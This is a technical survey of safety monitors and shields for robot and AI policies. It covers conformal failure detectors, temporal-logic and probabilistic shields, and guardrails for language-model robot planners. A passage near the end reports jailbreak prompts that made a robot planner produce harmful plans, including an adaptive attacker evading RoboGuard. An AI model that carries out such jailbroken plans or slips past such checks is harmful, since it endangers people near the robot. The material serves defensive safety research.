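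If $\alpha_t$ falls to zero, the bound becomes infinite and no error can exceed it, so $\alpha_t$ rises again. Similarly, $\alpha_t$ falls again if it reaches 1. Because $\alpha_t$ stays close to the range from 0 to 1, adding up all the updates shows that the share of $T$ forecasts whose errors exceed the bound differs from 5% by at most about $1/(\gamma T)$. With $\gamma = 0.01$, this is one percentage point after 10,000 forecasts. The guarantee holds however the world changes, whether or not the robot causes the change.

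This is only a partial solution, because the margin widens only after exceedances have happened. Exceedances can cluster just after a change, when the robot is most likely to cause harm, and still average 5% overall. A cluster can also make the monitor temporarily useless. With 99 calibration errors, five exceedances in a row lower $\alpha_t$ from 5% to 0.25%, where no finite bound exists. The monitor then raises an alarm at every step until 15 more forecasts have brought $\alpha_t$ back to 1%. ACoFi, a learned safety filter, uses the same kind of update.

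### Detecting failure without a written rule

It is easy to write a rule for keeping a minimum distance, but much harder to write one for folding a towel correctly. Detectors for generative policies therefore compute a failure score from data. Most predict whether the robot will fail at its task, which is related to safety but not the same. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* that a robot can behave unsafely while completing a task successfully. A detector trained on successful runs may classify such behaviour as normal.

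A common measure is balanced accuracy, which *ReAP* (2026) defines as the average of the share of failed runs that trigger an alarm and the share of successful runs that don't. Random guessing gives 50%.

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces FAIL-Detect, a failure detector built only from successful runs. Its best-performing score measures how unfamiliar the current observation is. A flow-matching network learns to turn familiar observations (camera features and the robot's state) into Gaussian noise. For a new observation $O$, the detector takes a single step, $Z = O + f_\theta(O, 0)$, and uses $\|Z\|^2$ as the score. This score tends to be much larger for unfamiliar observations than for familiar ones, which end up close to ordinary noise.

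The threshold varies over time because scores rise and fall even during successful runs. Xu and colleagues averaged the scores of some successful runs at each time step. For each of the other successful runs, they found the largest deviation from this average, scaled by the usual spread, and applied conformal prediction to these deviations. This gives a band that the scores of a new successful run should stay within from start to finish with 95% probability. Unlike the margin for the distance monitor, this threshold limits false alarms, not missed failures.

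Balanced accuracy with the best score for each setting averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on a real two-armed robot that folded towels and cleaned up spills. When the team calibrated the threshold under familiar conditions and then crumpled the towel or changed its colour, some versions raised an alarm in almost every successful run. Real runs are also slow to collect, and for five of the eight hardware settings the team had only 12 to 18 to set the width of the band, fewer than the 19 that a 5% guarantee requires. Xu and colleagues suggest adjusting the significance level during a run, as adaptive conformal inference does.

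### Comparing the signals

Another possible signal is disagreement between samples from the policy. STAC, an earlier detector that Xu and colleagues used for comparison, draws 256 action chunks at each step and measures how far they differ from the previous step's chunks where the two overlap in time. This took 1.45 seconds per step, compared with about 0.04 seconds for FAIL-Detect's score. In a simulated task where the robot places a square nut on a rod, STAC's mean detection time was 352 steps, more than twice the 151 steps that successful runs took on average. A time-varying threshold reduced the mean detection time to 119 steps, so much of the delay came from the original threshold.

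Disagreement can also be harmless, for example when a robot can go round an object on either side. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses entropy instead of variance. Entropy is low when the samples fall into two tight groups, even though the variance is large, and high when they are widely scattered. The paper's detector, FIPER, raises an alarm only if the entropy is high and the observations are unfamiliar, each measured over a short time window. Requiring both avoids alarms in new situations that the policy handles well, but the detector will miss a failure if the policy's actions are wrong and their entropy is low.

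*SAFE* (2025) presents a detector that feeds features from a VLA model's last hidden layer into a network of one or two layers, trained on successful and failed runs of many tasks. The paper compares detectors by ROC-AUC, the percentage of pairs of one failed and one successful run in which the failed run gets the higher score. Guessing would give 50. The table shows results for tasks the detectors were not trained on.

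| Signal | Simulation | Real robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of gripper commands across 10 samples | 71 | not tested |
| Unfamiliar internal features (FAIL-Detect's score, adapted) | 71 | 52 |
| Distance from features of past successes and failures | 74 | 60 |
| Small network trained on internal features (SAFE) | 78 | 64 |

The policy's own token probabilities performed close to chance on the real arm, with a ROC-AUC between 46 and 54 on unseen tasks. SAFE reached a ROC-AUC of 87 on the real arm for tasks from its training set, so most of its shortfall on unseen tasks comes from the change of task. The change also affected false alarms. The thresholds came from familiar tasks, and on three of five benchmarks the false-alarm rate on new tasks exceeded the chosen limit. SAFE's network adds less than a millisecond per step, while drawing ten samples made two VLA models 1.5 and 2.2 times slower.

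SAFE often raised an alarm before a human annotator judged that the robot needed help. In one simulated benchmark, it predicted 40% of the failures after the first time step. The robot had hardly moved by then, so the score probably reflected how hard the task and starting scene were.

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) splits a VLA model's activations into features that a person can name, such as "gripper near bowl" or "gripper closing next". If the second is active without the first, the monitor can report that the policy is about to close the gripper too early. With the VLA model $\pi_{0.5}$, the named features reached a ROC-AUC of 99.1, compared with 98.8 for the original activations, and caused half as many false alarms.

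*ActProbe* (2026) uses the size of each action chunk and its consistency with the previous one, and needs no access to the network's internals. On unseen tasks, its early-detection ROC-AUC was 9% higher than that of the other detectors. *RAFAIL* (2026) tracks relationships between the objects in a task. *SAFECAST* (2026) tests whether deliberately altering the training and calibration data makes a detector such as SAFE more robust to new conditions.

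### When a clock does as well

Many experiments stop a run as soon as the robot succeeds and let failed runs continue to a time limit. A detector can then score well just by flagging long runs. *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a clock that has no sensors and raises an alarm when a run lasts longer than most successful calibration runs. On PushT, a task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block, the clock had a balanced accuracy of 97%, compared with 71% for the detector FIPER. The clock matched or beat FIPER on four of five tasks.

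The clock did no better than FIPER on a measure that gives less credit for late alarms. But FIPER's early warnings were weak. Among runs still in progress after a quarter of the maximum time, its balanced accuracy was 53% to 67% on the four tasks with enough data. To confirm the cause, Li and colleagues recorded 816 new simulated runs of another policy. Changing only the rule for ending a run raised the clock's balanced accuracy from 50% to 96.5%.

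*SAFE* avoids part of this problem. In simulations that stop when the robot succeeds, it compares all runs of a task only up to the length of the shortest one. Without such a correction, high accuracy over complete runs is poor evidence that a detector can warn in time.

### After the alarm

An alarm prevents harm only if the robot is still in the safe set when the fallback takes over. Suppose the robot approaching a person at 0.8 m/s needs 0.25 seconds from measurement to braking. It travels 0.2 m in that time and another 0.16 m while braking, so the measurement that triggers the alarm must come at least 0.66 m from the person for the robot to stop 0.3 m away. If a human operator has to press a button and the whole delay is 1.5 seconds, the distance rises to 1.66 m. Stopping may also be the wrong response. If an arm is losing its grip on a glass, braking won't keep the glass from falling.

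In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) measured in simulation how late in a run a response can still prevent failure. They saved the state of the simulator and the policy at regular intervals, then restarted many times from each saved point. Out of 66 failed runs of one VLA model, only 14 contained a point from which the policy, if left to continue, had an estimated success rate of at least 50%. Adding a scripted recovery, in which the arm freezes, releases the object if necessary and pulls back, raised this to 34 runs. The last such point came at a median of step 64 out of 220. A monitor that checked whether the arm was still moving caught 88% of the failures, but on average only at step 133.

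False alarms also waste time. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues considered a robot that stops and starts again after every alarm, and measured time in units of one reset. A failed run that continues to the time limit wastes about 0.23 units, while a false alarm adds about 1.3 for the reset and the new attempt. In 1,000 runs with 137 failures, a perfect detector that recognised every failure at the start would save about 31 units. About 24 false alarms, or 2.8% of the successful runs, would cancel this saving. For the two main policies, this break-even rate was between 2.0% and 3.3%. A SAFE-style detector with a target of 5% had a false-alarm rate of 26.5% on new tasks.

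This calculation includes time but not injury or damage, and every failure in the experiment was a harmless timeout. If a missed failure could hurt someone, far more false alarms are acceptable, as long as the response to them is safe.

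## Shields built from temporal-logic rules

A runtime monitor may raise its alarm too late to prevent a violation. A shield avoids this by allowing only actions that leave the robot able to keep obeying its rule. A program finds these actions before the robot starts work by checking every state in a model of the robot and its surroundings.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues applied this idea to reinforcement learning, where a policy learns by trial and error from rewards. The policy tries many actions before there is any evidence about their consequences, so the shield has to protect the robot during training as well as afterwards.

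### Turning a rule into a game

The construction translates a temporal-logic rule into a safety automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that reads the robot's behaviour one step at a time and enters an error state as soon as the robot breaks the rule. In one of the paper's grid worlds, the robot must not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. The robot's position alone doesn't show how long it has been there, so the automaton counts the steps. It resets the count to 0 when the robot leaves the bomb and enters the error state on a third consecutive step there. The rule "always not collided" requires no memory, so its automaton has just one state besides the error state.

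The shield also needs a model of what can happen after each action. Alshiekh and colleagues use a coarse model without probabilities, which they call an abstraction. It must include everything that can happen in the robot's real surroundings, and it may also include things that never happen there.

Suppose a robot fetches goods from a shelf in a narrow corridor. The model divides the corridor into ten cells, each 1 m long, with the shelf at cell 4. A side bay next to cell 1 gives the robot room to let other vehicles past. A cart enters at cell 10 and drives towards the bay at up to 1.4 m/s. Once a second, the robot retreats one cell towards the bay, waits, or advances one cell towards the shelf, and then the cart moves. The cart can cross up to two cell boundaries in a second at that speed, so in the model it advances zero, one or two cells.

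The automaton and the model together define a game. One player chooses the robot's actions, and the other chooses the cart's movements and wins if the robot ever breaks the rule. Each state of the game combines a state of the automaton with a state of the model. With five places for the robot and ten for the cart, the corridor has 50 combinations of positions. A rule with a counter from 0 to 2 would triple that number.

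The winning region is the set of states from which the robot can obey the rule for ever, however the cart moves. The program finds it by starting with all states that don't violate the rule and repeatedly removing those from which the cart can force the robot out of the set:

$$W_0 = \{\text{states without a violation}\}, \qquad W_{k+1} = \{\, s \in W_k : \text{some action leads only to states in } W_k \,\}$$

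In the corridor, a collision happens when the cart reaches the robot's cell. Suppose the robot is in cell 2 and the cart in cell 3. The robot's best move is to retreat to cell 1, but the cart can follow it there by advancing two cells. The program therefore removes this state in the first round, along with the states where the robot is in cell 3 and the cart in cell 4, and where the robot is in cell 4 and the cart in cell 5. A robot in cell 1 is still safe, because it can get into the bay. In the second round, the program removes the states with the robot in cell 3 and the cart in cell 5, and with the robot in cell 4 and the cart in cell 6, because even a retreat from these can lead to a state removed in the first round. The third round removes the state with the robot in cell 4 and the cart in cell 7, and after that nothing changes. In all the remaining states, and only in those, the cart's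 cell number is at least twice the robot's.

The shield allows an action if every state the action can lead to is in the winning region. For each action, the table gives the lowest-numbered cell the cart can be in for the shield to allow that action.

| Robot's position | Retreat | Wait | Advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bay | – | any | 4 |
| Cell 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Cell 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Cell 3 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
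| Cell 4 (shelf) | 8 | 10 | – |

The paper's example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. When the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in per second. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second, whether or not the valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds. The game has 602 states, and the resulting shield never lets the valve open when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow would add 6 litres. When the tank is nearly empty, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because the tank can lose 3 litres in three seconds with the valve closed.

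### Offering a list or correcting the choice

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places to put the shield. A preemptive shield comes before the policy and gives it a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield comes after the policy and replaces the chosen action if it is unsafe.

Preemptive and post-posed shields are equally safe, but the robot can behave quite differently under each. Suppose the robot is in cell 2, the cart is in cell 7, and the policy gives advancing a probability of 60%, waiting 30% and retreating 10%. The shield has to block advancing. With a preemptive shield, the policy chooses between the other two actions, and rescaling their probabilities gives 75% for waiting and 25% for retreating. A post-posed shield that always substitutes a retreat makes the robot retreat 70% of the time. If the policy ranks its actions, the shield can instead substitute the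 highest-ranked safe one. Here that is waiting, so the robot waits 90% of the time and stays closer to the shelf.

According to the 2025 article by Könighofer and colleagues, a preemptive shield is easy to add to several common learning algorithms because they have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions. Adding one to an algorithm without such a version can be difficult. A post-posed shield works with any policy, including one that has finished training. During training, however, the robot may receive a reward for an action that the policy didn't choose, so the algorithm can link the reward to the wrong action. Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the reward to the action that the robot carried out.

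### Correctness and minimum interference

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields are correct, meaning that the robot never breaks the rule and the shield always leaves at least one action available. The proof is the same induction as for safety layers in general, with the winning region as the safe set.

The proof assumes that the surroundings do only what the model allows. If the cart advances three cells in one step, the robot wins the game by definition, and the guarantee no longer holds. Without this rule, a single event that the model rules out could force the shield to block every action.

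Minimum interference means that the shield blocks an action only if some sequence of cart movements after that action leads to a violation, whatever the robot does. In a world where every movement allowed by the model has a positive probability, the blocked action carries a real risk that no later behaviour of the policy can remove. Nothing the robot has observed so far rules out this world, so a shield that guarantees safety in every world consistent with the model has to block the action.

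This property holds relative to the model. A real cart covers at most 7 m in five seconds, but in the model it can advance ten cells, so the shield blocks some actions in the corridor that would be harmless in practice.

### Effects on learning

The paper's shields for two grid worlds, a simulated car and the water tank took between 0.6 and 2 seconds to compute. The car had to drive round a block in an area of 480 by 480 pixels, and its shield's only input was which side of the car, if any, had a wall less than 60 pixels away. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training.

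The paper plots the effect on learning speed but reports no numbers for it. Shielded policies learned faster in the car task and tended to learn faster in the grid worlds. In the water tank, policies became optimal with or without a shield, but significantly sooner with one. In Seaquest, a submarine video game, the shield enforced its two rules without changing the score.

Learning is faster partly because the shield supplies extra information. If the policy ranks three actions and all are unsafe, it can learn in one step about those three and the one the robot carried out. In the larger grid world, the only version that found the best path ranked its actions and received no penalty for proposing unsafe ones.

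Könighofer and colleagues report a similar result for a delivery drone that has to avoid a second drone. They computed the shield as if the second drone were trying to cause a collision. Avoiding it was the hard part of the task, so the shielded policy learned in a fraction of the time and never collided. But they warn that a shield can slow learning, because experience of unsafe states can help a policy generalise.

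A policy trained with a shield may not be safe without it. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) trained policies to play a two-player version of the game Snake. In most of their experiments, policies trained with a shield behaved less safely when later run without one than policies that had never had a shield, even if they had been penalised for every blocked action during training. A robot trained with a shield should therefore continue to use it after training.

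### Too many states

According to the 2025 article, the time needed to compute the winning region grows only linearly with the size of the game. But the size grows exponentially with the number of variables. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, studied a line of cars that must each stay less than 200 m behind the car ahead without hitting it. Every second, each car changes its speed by −2, 0 or 2 m/s, within a range from −10 to 20 m/s. With speeds in steps of 2 m/s and distances in whole metres, two cars have about 51,000 combinations and three cars about 162 million. For three cars, the team stopped computing a single shield after 12 hours, when the computation was less than 3% complete.

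Their solution is to compute a separate shield for each car. A car with another behind it can't ensure its own safety, because it can't prevent the car behind from hitting it, and in the model a damaged car comes to a standstill and may hit the car ahead. The team therefore started at the back of the line. The rear car's shield guarantees that it will not hit the car ahead, so that car's shield can assume this and deal only with what is in front. The same reasoning applies to each car up the line. When the team reduced the maximum distance to 50 m to make a comparison possible, a single shield took 78 minutes to compute and separate shields took 3 seconds. With the full 200 m, computing the shield for one car took 6.5 seconds, and the team reused it for a line of ten cars. The cars don't have to communicate, but engineers must find suitable guarantees by hand, and the method needs an order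 in which each car relies only on cars earlier in the order.

Another way to reduce the computation is to leave out variables that don't affect safety, such as the robot's destination. Könighofer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that shields can handle environments with billions of states this way, though real applications may involve far more.

Online shielding avoids computing the whole winning region. In the 2022 paper's example, a service robot chooses a direction only at the end of a corridor. While it travels there, the shield models the states that the robot and others nearby could reach soon after the next decision. It then blocks any choice whose risk of a violation within that period is too high.

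A shield that doesn't look far enough ahead can let the robot move into a position where a collision can no longer be ruled out. Suppose the robot in the earlier corridor is in cell 3 and the cart is in cell 8. If the robot advances to the shelf, the cart may move to cell 6. The robot then retreats to cell 3 as the cart reaches cell 4, and after another retreat they can collide in cell 2. A shield that looks two steps ahead would allow the robot to advance, but a three-step shield would not. In this corridor, looking four steps ahead is enough to make the same decisions as a shield that uses the full winning region.

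The 2022 paper recommends looking ahead more steps than there are between neighbouring decision points. It also notes that the computation has no guaranteed maximum time. The method is therefore suitable only if the robot can safely wait for the answer, which rules out tasks such as catching a fall.

### Continuous motion and uncertain positions

Real robots move continuously, so a finite model has to round their positions to cells. To stay conservative, it must include every cell the robot or cart could reach from any point in its current cell. This is why the cart in the corridor can advance two cells, or 2 m, in the model, although it travels only 1.4 m in a second. With 0.5 m cells it could advance three cells, or 1.5 m, which is much closer to the actual distance. But halving the cell size doubles the number of positions for both the robot and the cart, so the game becomes four times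 as large. Könighofer and colleagues mention shields for continuous systems that use such grids, and others that calculate directly with sets of reachable states. They note that continuous systems make the computation harder both in theory and in practice.

Uncertain measurements make the shield more cautious. If they place the cart only within cells 7 to 9, the shield may allow only actions that are safe for every cell in that range. For a robot in cell 2, this rules out advancing. Könighofer and colleagues explain that computing policies under partial observation is hard, and in some cases no algorithm can do it. A shield can still be safe if it blocks every unsafe action along with some safe ones, and researchers have built such shields for non-trivial examples. However, a shield can't correct a vision system that fails to recognise the cart.

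### When the model is wrong

The most serious problem for a shield is an event that the model excludes. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, deal with it by writing down the assumptions explicitly and changing them when they fail. They use a restricted form of temporal logic called GR(1):

$$\left(\theta_e \wedge \Box\rho_e \wedge \bigwedge_i \Box\Diamond J^e_i\right) \rightarrow \left(\theta_s \wedge \Box\rho_s \wedge \bigwedge_j \Box\Diamond J^s_j\right)$$

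The left side states the assumptions about the surroundings, and the right side states what the system guarantees. On each side, $\theta$ describes the starting conditions, $\rho$ the permitted changes from one step to the next, and $\Box\Diamond J$ things that have to happen again and again. The $\Box\Diamond J$ terms let the rule require progress as well as safety. Computation time for GR(1) grows polynomially with the size of the problem, compared with doubly exponential growth for full linear temporal logic.

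The main example is a pump in a mine. The pump must run after the water gets high, and it must stay off after methane appears, because running it could cause an explosion. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the two rules conflict, and the shield has no valid action.

When the system detects this, it pauses the policy and starts a repair. A learning program first weakens the assumptions until they allow what has just happened. A second program then checks whether the guarantees are still achievable. If they aren't, it produces a strategy by which the surroundings could force the system to break them, and the learning program uses this strategy to weaken the guarantees. The repaired rule for the pump is to run after high water only if there is no methane. The paper proves that the new specification is achievable and consistent with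 the observed events.

In tests where high water and methane occurred together, a policy with a fixed shield for both rules failed every time, while one with the adaptive shield always obeyed the repaired rules. A fixed controller built from the repaired specification also obeyed them every time, but lost about 1,018 points per run, compared with 765 for the adaptive system. In Seaquest, the team made the submarine's oxygen run out faster than in the model. The fixed shield failed in every test, while the adaptive one always prevented the oxygen from running out, partly by giving up some of the places the submarine was supposed to reach.

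The repair makes the failure visible, which is an advantage over a fixed shield, but it comes after an event that may already have caused harm. If a cart in the corridor advances three cells and stops just short of the robot, the system can compute a new shield that allows for faster carts and won't let the robot go beyond cell 2 while a cart is approaching. The new shield is too late if the cart has already hit the robot. Logic alone also can't determine which rule to weaken. Weakening the methane rule would have resolved the pump's conflict as well, but at the risk of an explosion.

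### Plans written by language models

Many robots that take instructions in ordinary language use a large language model to write a plan, with steps such as "go to the kitchen" and "pick up the cup". Because these steps are discrete, a safety automaton can check them directly. But the rules usually start out in ordinary language too, and have to be translated into logic.

Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, used a language model for the translation and asked experts to check the result. For example, the rule that the robot must not pick up the pie before the fish is in the fridge becomes

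$$\neg\,\text{holding(pie)}\ \,\mathcal{U}\,\ \text{in(fish, fridge)}$$

The system checks each action as the planner proposes it. If the action would break a rule, the system blocks it, explains why in words and asks the planner for another.

The team tested this on 20 simulated household tasks, with one to five rules each. The planner, GPT-4, obeyed the rules in 56% of runs when they were only in its prompt. When the rules were automatically translated into formulas, the share rose to 84% in a set of navigation tasks and 94% in tasks with objects. It reached 100% in both after experts verified the formulas. Task success was 98% with the verified formulas but 76% and 88% with the unverified ones, because some wrong rules blocked useful actions. On a real four-legged robot with up to ten rules, the system with verified formulas again had no violations, while the safety rate was 34% when the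 rules were only in the prompt.

Experts can't check formulas for every new room, though. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, a system that generates the formulas while the robot works. A separate language model receives general rules such as "do not harm humans", a description of the robot's abilities and a map of the objects and places around it. It reasons step by step about how each rule applies there and writes temporal-logic formulas. This model never sees the user's instructions, so a malicious user can't prompt it directly. An automaton then checks the robot's plan against the formulas. If the plan fails, RoboGuard replaces it with one that satisfies them.

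The team used prompts designed to bypass the safety training of the robot's planner and make it produce harmful plans. In simulation, the strongest of these attacks produced unsafe plans in 92.3% of attempts without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. When the attacker could see how RoboGuard worked and adapt, the rate was 5.2%. On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard stopped all of the harmful plans. It never prevented a safe task, either in simulation or on the real robot.

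A theorem guarantees that RoboGuard's final plan always satisfies the formulas, so the remaining failures must come from the formulas themselves. To write suitable formulas, the language model sometimes had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. In one set of environments, leaving out the model's step-by-step reasoning raised the rate of unsafe plans from 4.3% to 12.8%, even though the theorem still applied.

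Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, retested RoboGuard and found that every harmful plan it let through went back to a wrong formula. In one case, the user asked the robot to put an oven mitt on the counter and leave the oven on with its door open. The language model wrote the rule

$$\Box\,\neg\,\text{switchoff(oven)}$$

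which forbids turning the oven off. The automaton enforced this rule correctly, so the hazardous plan passed.

The same paper tests SafePlan, which screens the instruction before it checks the plan. The paper also introduces RuleGraph, which divides an instruction into parts, rejects the harmful ones and plans only the rest. The table compares them on RoboGuard's set of 70 harmful instructions and on 97 longer ones, most of which mix harmless and harmful requests. A mixed instruction counts as handled correctly only if the robot's plan includes all the harmless parts and none of the harmful ones.

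| System | Harmful plans, 70 harmful instructions | Harmful plans, 97 longer instructions | Longer instructions handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 98.6% | 100% | 0% |
| RoboGuard | 5.7% | 9.3% | 16.5% |
| SafePlan | 2.9% | 5.2% | 19.6% |
| RuleGraph | 0% | 0% | 83.5% |

RuleGraph leaves the rules in ordinary language, which avoids the problem of translating them into temporal logic, and has a language model judge whether each plan obeys them. It therefore can't prove that a plan obeys the rules. Its evidence is statistical, and zero failures in 97 instructions are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%.

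Other systems keep the logic and try to improve the formulas. SELP, as Taheri and colleagues describe it, translates an instruction several times and uses the majority result. This should help against random mistakes, but not if the model mistranslates the instruction the same way each time. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a system that reviews completed runs, turns unsafe behaviour into new temporal-logic rules and removes rules that block too much. Like GR(1) repair, it responds to a failure only after it has happened. Kim and colleagues point out that restricting the translator to well-formed formulas also helps, but such a formula can still miss what the user meant by "safe".

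Even a correct formula covers only what the plan mentions. RoboGuard can forbid the robot from driving to where a person is standing, but its formulas don't describe speed or braking distance. A check of the robot's movements is needed to ensure that it stops in time when someone steps into its path.

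## Shields that limit the probability of harm

A shield built from a temporal-logic rule needs a winning region, and sometimes no such region exists. For example, when a delivery drone flies among buildings in gusts that can push it in any direction, every action carries some risk of a crash. A shield that allows no risk would have to block every action. Engineers can instead accept a small probability of harm, up to the risk threshold $\nu$. This limit is difficult to enforce because $\nu$ applies to the whole run and the shield checks one action at a time.

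### Comparing each action with the safest one

For each state $s$ of a Markov decision process, let $V_{\min}(s)$ be the lowest probability of ever reaching a bad state that any policy can achieve from there. A model checker can find these values by starting with 1 for bad states and 0 for all others, then repeatedly replacing the value of every other state with the risk of its safest action until the numbers settle. The risk of an action $a$ is the average over the states it can lead to:

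$$Q_{\min}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\, V_{\min}(s')$$

If an action causes a collision 5% of the time and otherwise leads to a state with a minimal risk of 2%, its risk is $0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.02 = 6.9\%$. This figure assumes the robot acts as safely as possible from then on.

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, used these numbers to define the δ-shield. It blocks an action if

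$$\delta \cdot Q_{\min}(s,a) > V_{\min}(s)$$

With $\delta = 0.5$, the shield blocks every action that is more than twice as risky as the safest one. With $\delta = 1$ only the safest actions remain, and with $\delta = 0$ the shield blocks nothing. Because the shield compares each action with the safest one available, the robot always has at least one action left, whereas a fixed limit on risk could block every action in a dangerous state.

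The team tested the shield on the video game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. They learned how the ghosts move by observing them in small mazes, then built a model that contains only the positions of the player and the ghosts. For one classic maze, this model has about $10^{12}$ states. Including which dots are left would increase that to $10^{50}$. To make the computation manageable, they treated each ghost separately and looked only ten steps ahead. Without a limit on the number of steps, the probability of being caught would often be 1 whatever the player did.

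With one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. With two ghosts, the share rose from 4% to 40%, and with three, from 1% to 7%. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, the player won no games with or without the shield, though the shield raised its average score from −129 to 340. Ten steps of warning are too few for the player to avoid being surrounded by three or four ghosts. Computing the shield for the largest maze took about five and a half hours on a single processor core.

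In a second test, a simulated forklift had to deliver packages in a warehouse without hitting other forklifts in narrow aisles. It completed 16% of runs without a shield, 31% with a shield at the two crossings nearest the exit, and 71% with a shield at the nearest eight. Shielding additional crossings made little difference.

### Small risks that pass one at a time

These results show fewer accidents, but the δ-shield doesn't guarantee any particular limit. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices can still lead to a violation with high probability. Heck and colleagues illustrate the problem with a three-step example, adapted here to a delivery robot. In each of the first two stages, the robot can take a shortcut with a 10% risk of collision or a detour with none. The third stage has only one route, with a 10% risk. The risk threshold for the whole delivery is 20%.

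The lowest possible risk at the start is 10%, because the robot can take both detours. If it takes the first shortcut and is careful afterwards, its risk is $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 19\%$. Half of 19% is less than 10%, so a δ-shield with $\delta = 0.5$ allows the shortcut. At the second stage the numbers are exactly the same, and the shield allows that shortcut too. A robot that takes both has a total risk of

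$$1 - 0.9^3 = 27.1\%$$

The calculation at the first stage assumed that the robot would be careful at the second, but nothing forced it to be. A fixed limit of 20% on each action has the same flaw, since each shortcut has a risk of 19% when the robot reaches it. A stricter shield with $\delta = 0.6$ blocks both shortcuts, although the robot could safely take either one alone. To allow one shortcut but not both, the shield has to keep a record of what the robot has already done.

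Probabilistic logic shields also work locally, but they change the probabilities of actions instead of blocking them. They multiply the policy's probability for each action by the probability that the action is safe, and then rescale the results to sum to 100%. If the policy chooses between the first shortcut and the detour with equal probability, the shield changes the probabilities to 47% and 53%. A policy that always takes the shortcut is unchanged, because rescaling returns its only action to 100%. This method makes risky actions less likely, but it doesn't enforce a threshold on its own either.

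### Why a perfect shield is impossible

With a threshold of zero, a shield can be both correct, meaning that it makes every policy safe, and minimally interfering, meaning that it leaves safe policies unchanged. Heck and colleagues prove that this combination is impossible in general for any threshold between 0 and 1. Their proof uses a model with only five states.

Suppose a lift takes a robot to floor A or floor B, each with probability one half. On either floor, the robot can wait, which is safe, or go, which always ends in a collision. The five states are the lift, the two floors, a collision and a safe finish. The risk threshold is $\nu = 0.5$. Three policies matter:

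| Policy | Floor A | Floor B | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | go | wait | 50% |
| 2 | wait | go | 50% |
| 3 | go | go | 100% |

Policies 1 and 2 just meet the threshold, so a perfect shield would have to allow their actions. If the robot arrives on floor A and the policy proposes to go, the shield can't block this, because the policy may be policy 1. The shield can't block going on floor B either, because the policy may be policy 2. But then it never blocks policy 3, which always ends in a collision.

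The cause is a lack of information. Whether "go" is acceptable on floor A depends on what the policy would have done on floor B, and the robot never visits both floors in one run. The probability of harm depends on the whole tree of possible runs, but the shield observes only one path through it. With a threshold of zero, the other branches don't matter, because any chance of a collision on floor A already breaks the rule. Unless it receives more information about the policy, a shield has to sacrifice either some safety or some of the policy's freedom, however much computing power it has.

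### Keeping an account of the risk

Heck and colleagues define an optimistic shield, which gives up some safety, and a pessimistic shield, which gives up some of the robot's freedom. Both keep a running total along the path the robot has taken, but they make different assumptions about the branches it hasn't taken.

The optimistic shield assumes that the policy would have been as safe as possible everywhere else. It adds up the incurred risk, which is the extra risk compared with the safest behaviour:

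$$\text{irisk} = \sum_k \Pr(h_k)\,\bigl(Q_{\min}(s_k, d_{k+1}) - V_{\min}(s_k)\bigr)$$

Here $h_k$ is the robot's history up to step $k$, and $\Pr(h_k)$ is the probability of that history given the policy's choices so far. The choice $d_{k+1}$ is the policy's whole distribution over actions, and its risk is the average of the risks of the individual actions. The shield does not change the policy's choices as long as the incurred risk is at most $\nu - V_{\min}(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. Once the incurred risk exceeds this limit, the shield allows only the safest actions.

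In the three-stage delivery, this allowance is $0.2 - 0.1 = 0.1$. Suppose the policy chooses between the first shortcut and the detour with equal probability. The average risk is $0.5 \times 0.19 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.145$, so the incurred risk is 0.045 and the shield allows the choice. If the policy had chosen the shortcut with certainty, the incurred risk would have been 0.09. The second shortcut would then have raised it to $0.09 + 0.9 \times 0.09 = 0.171$, which exceeds the allowance, so the shield would have blocked it and kept the total risk from reaching 27.1%.

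But the optimistic shield isn't safe for every policy, because on each path it counts only the risk taken on that path. Suppose the policy makes the 50/50 choice at the first stage and then always takes the second shortcut. If the robot has taken the detour, which happens with probability 0.5, the second shortcut adds $0.5 \times 0.09 = 0.045$ and brings the total to 0.09. If it has taken the first shortcut unharmed, which happens with probability 0.45, the total is 0.0855. Both totals are below 0.1, so the shield never intervenes, yet the policy's overall risk is 23.05%.

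The pessimistic shield instead assumes that the policy will take the greatest possible risks wherever its behaviour hasn't yet been observed. It adds up how much safer the policy has been than that worst case. At the first stage of the delivery, the 50/50 choice followed by the worst possible behaviour has the same risk of 23.05%, which is above 20%, so the shield blocks the choice. This shield does guarantee that every policy stays within the threshold, but it also interferes with policies that would have been careful later.

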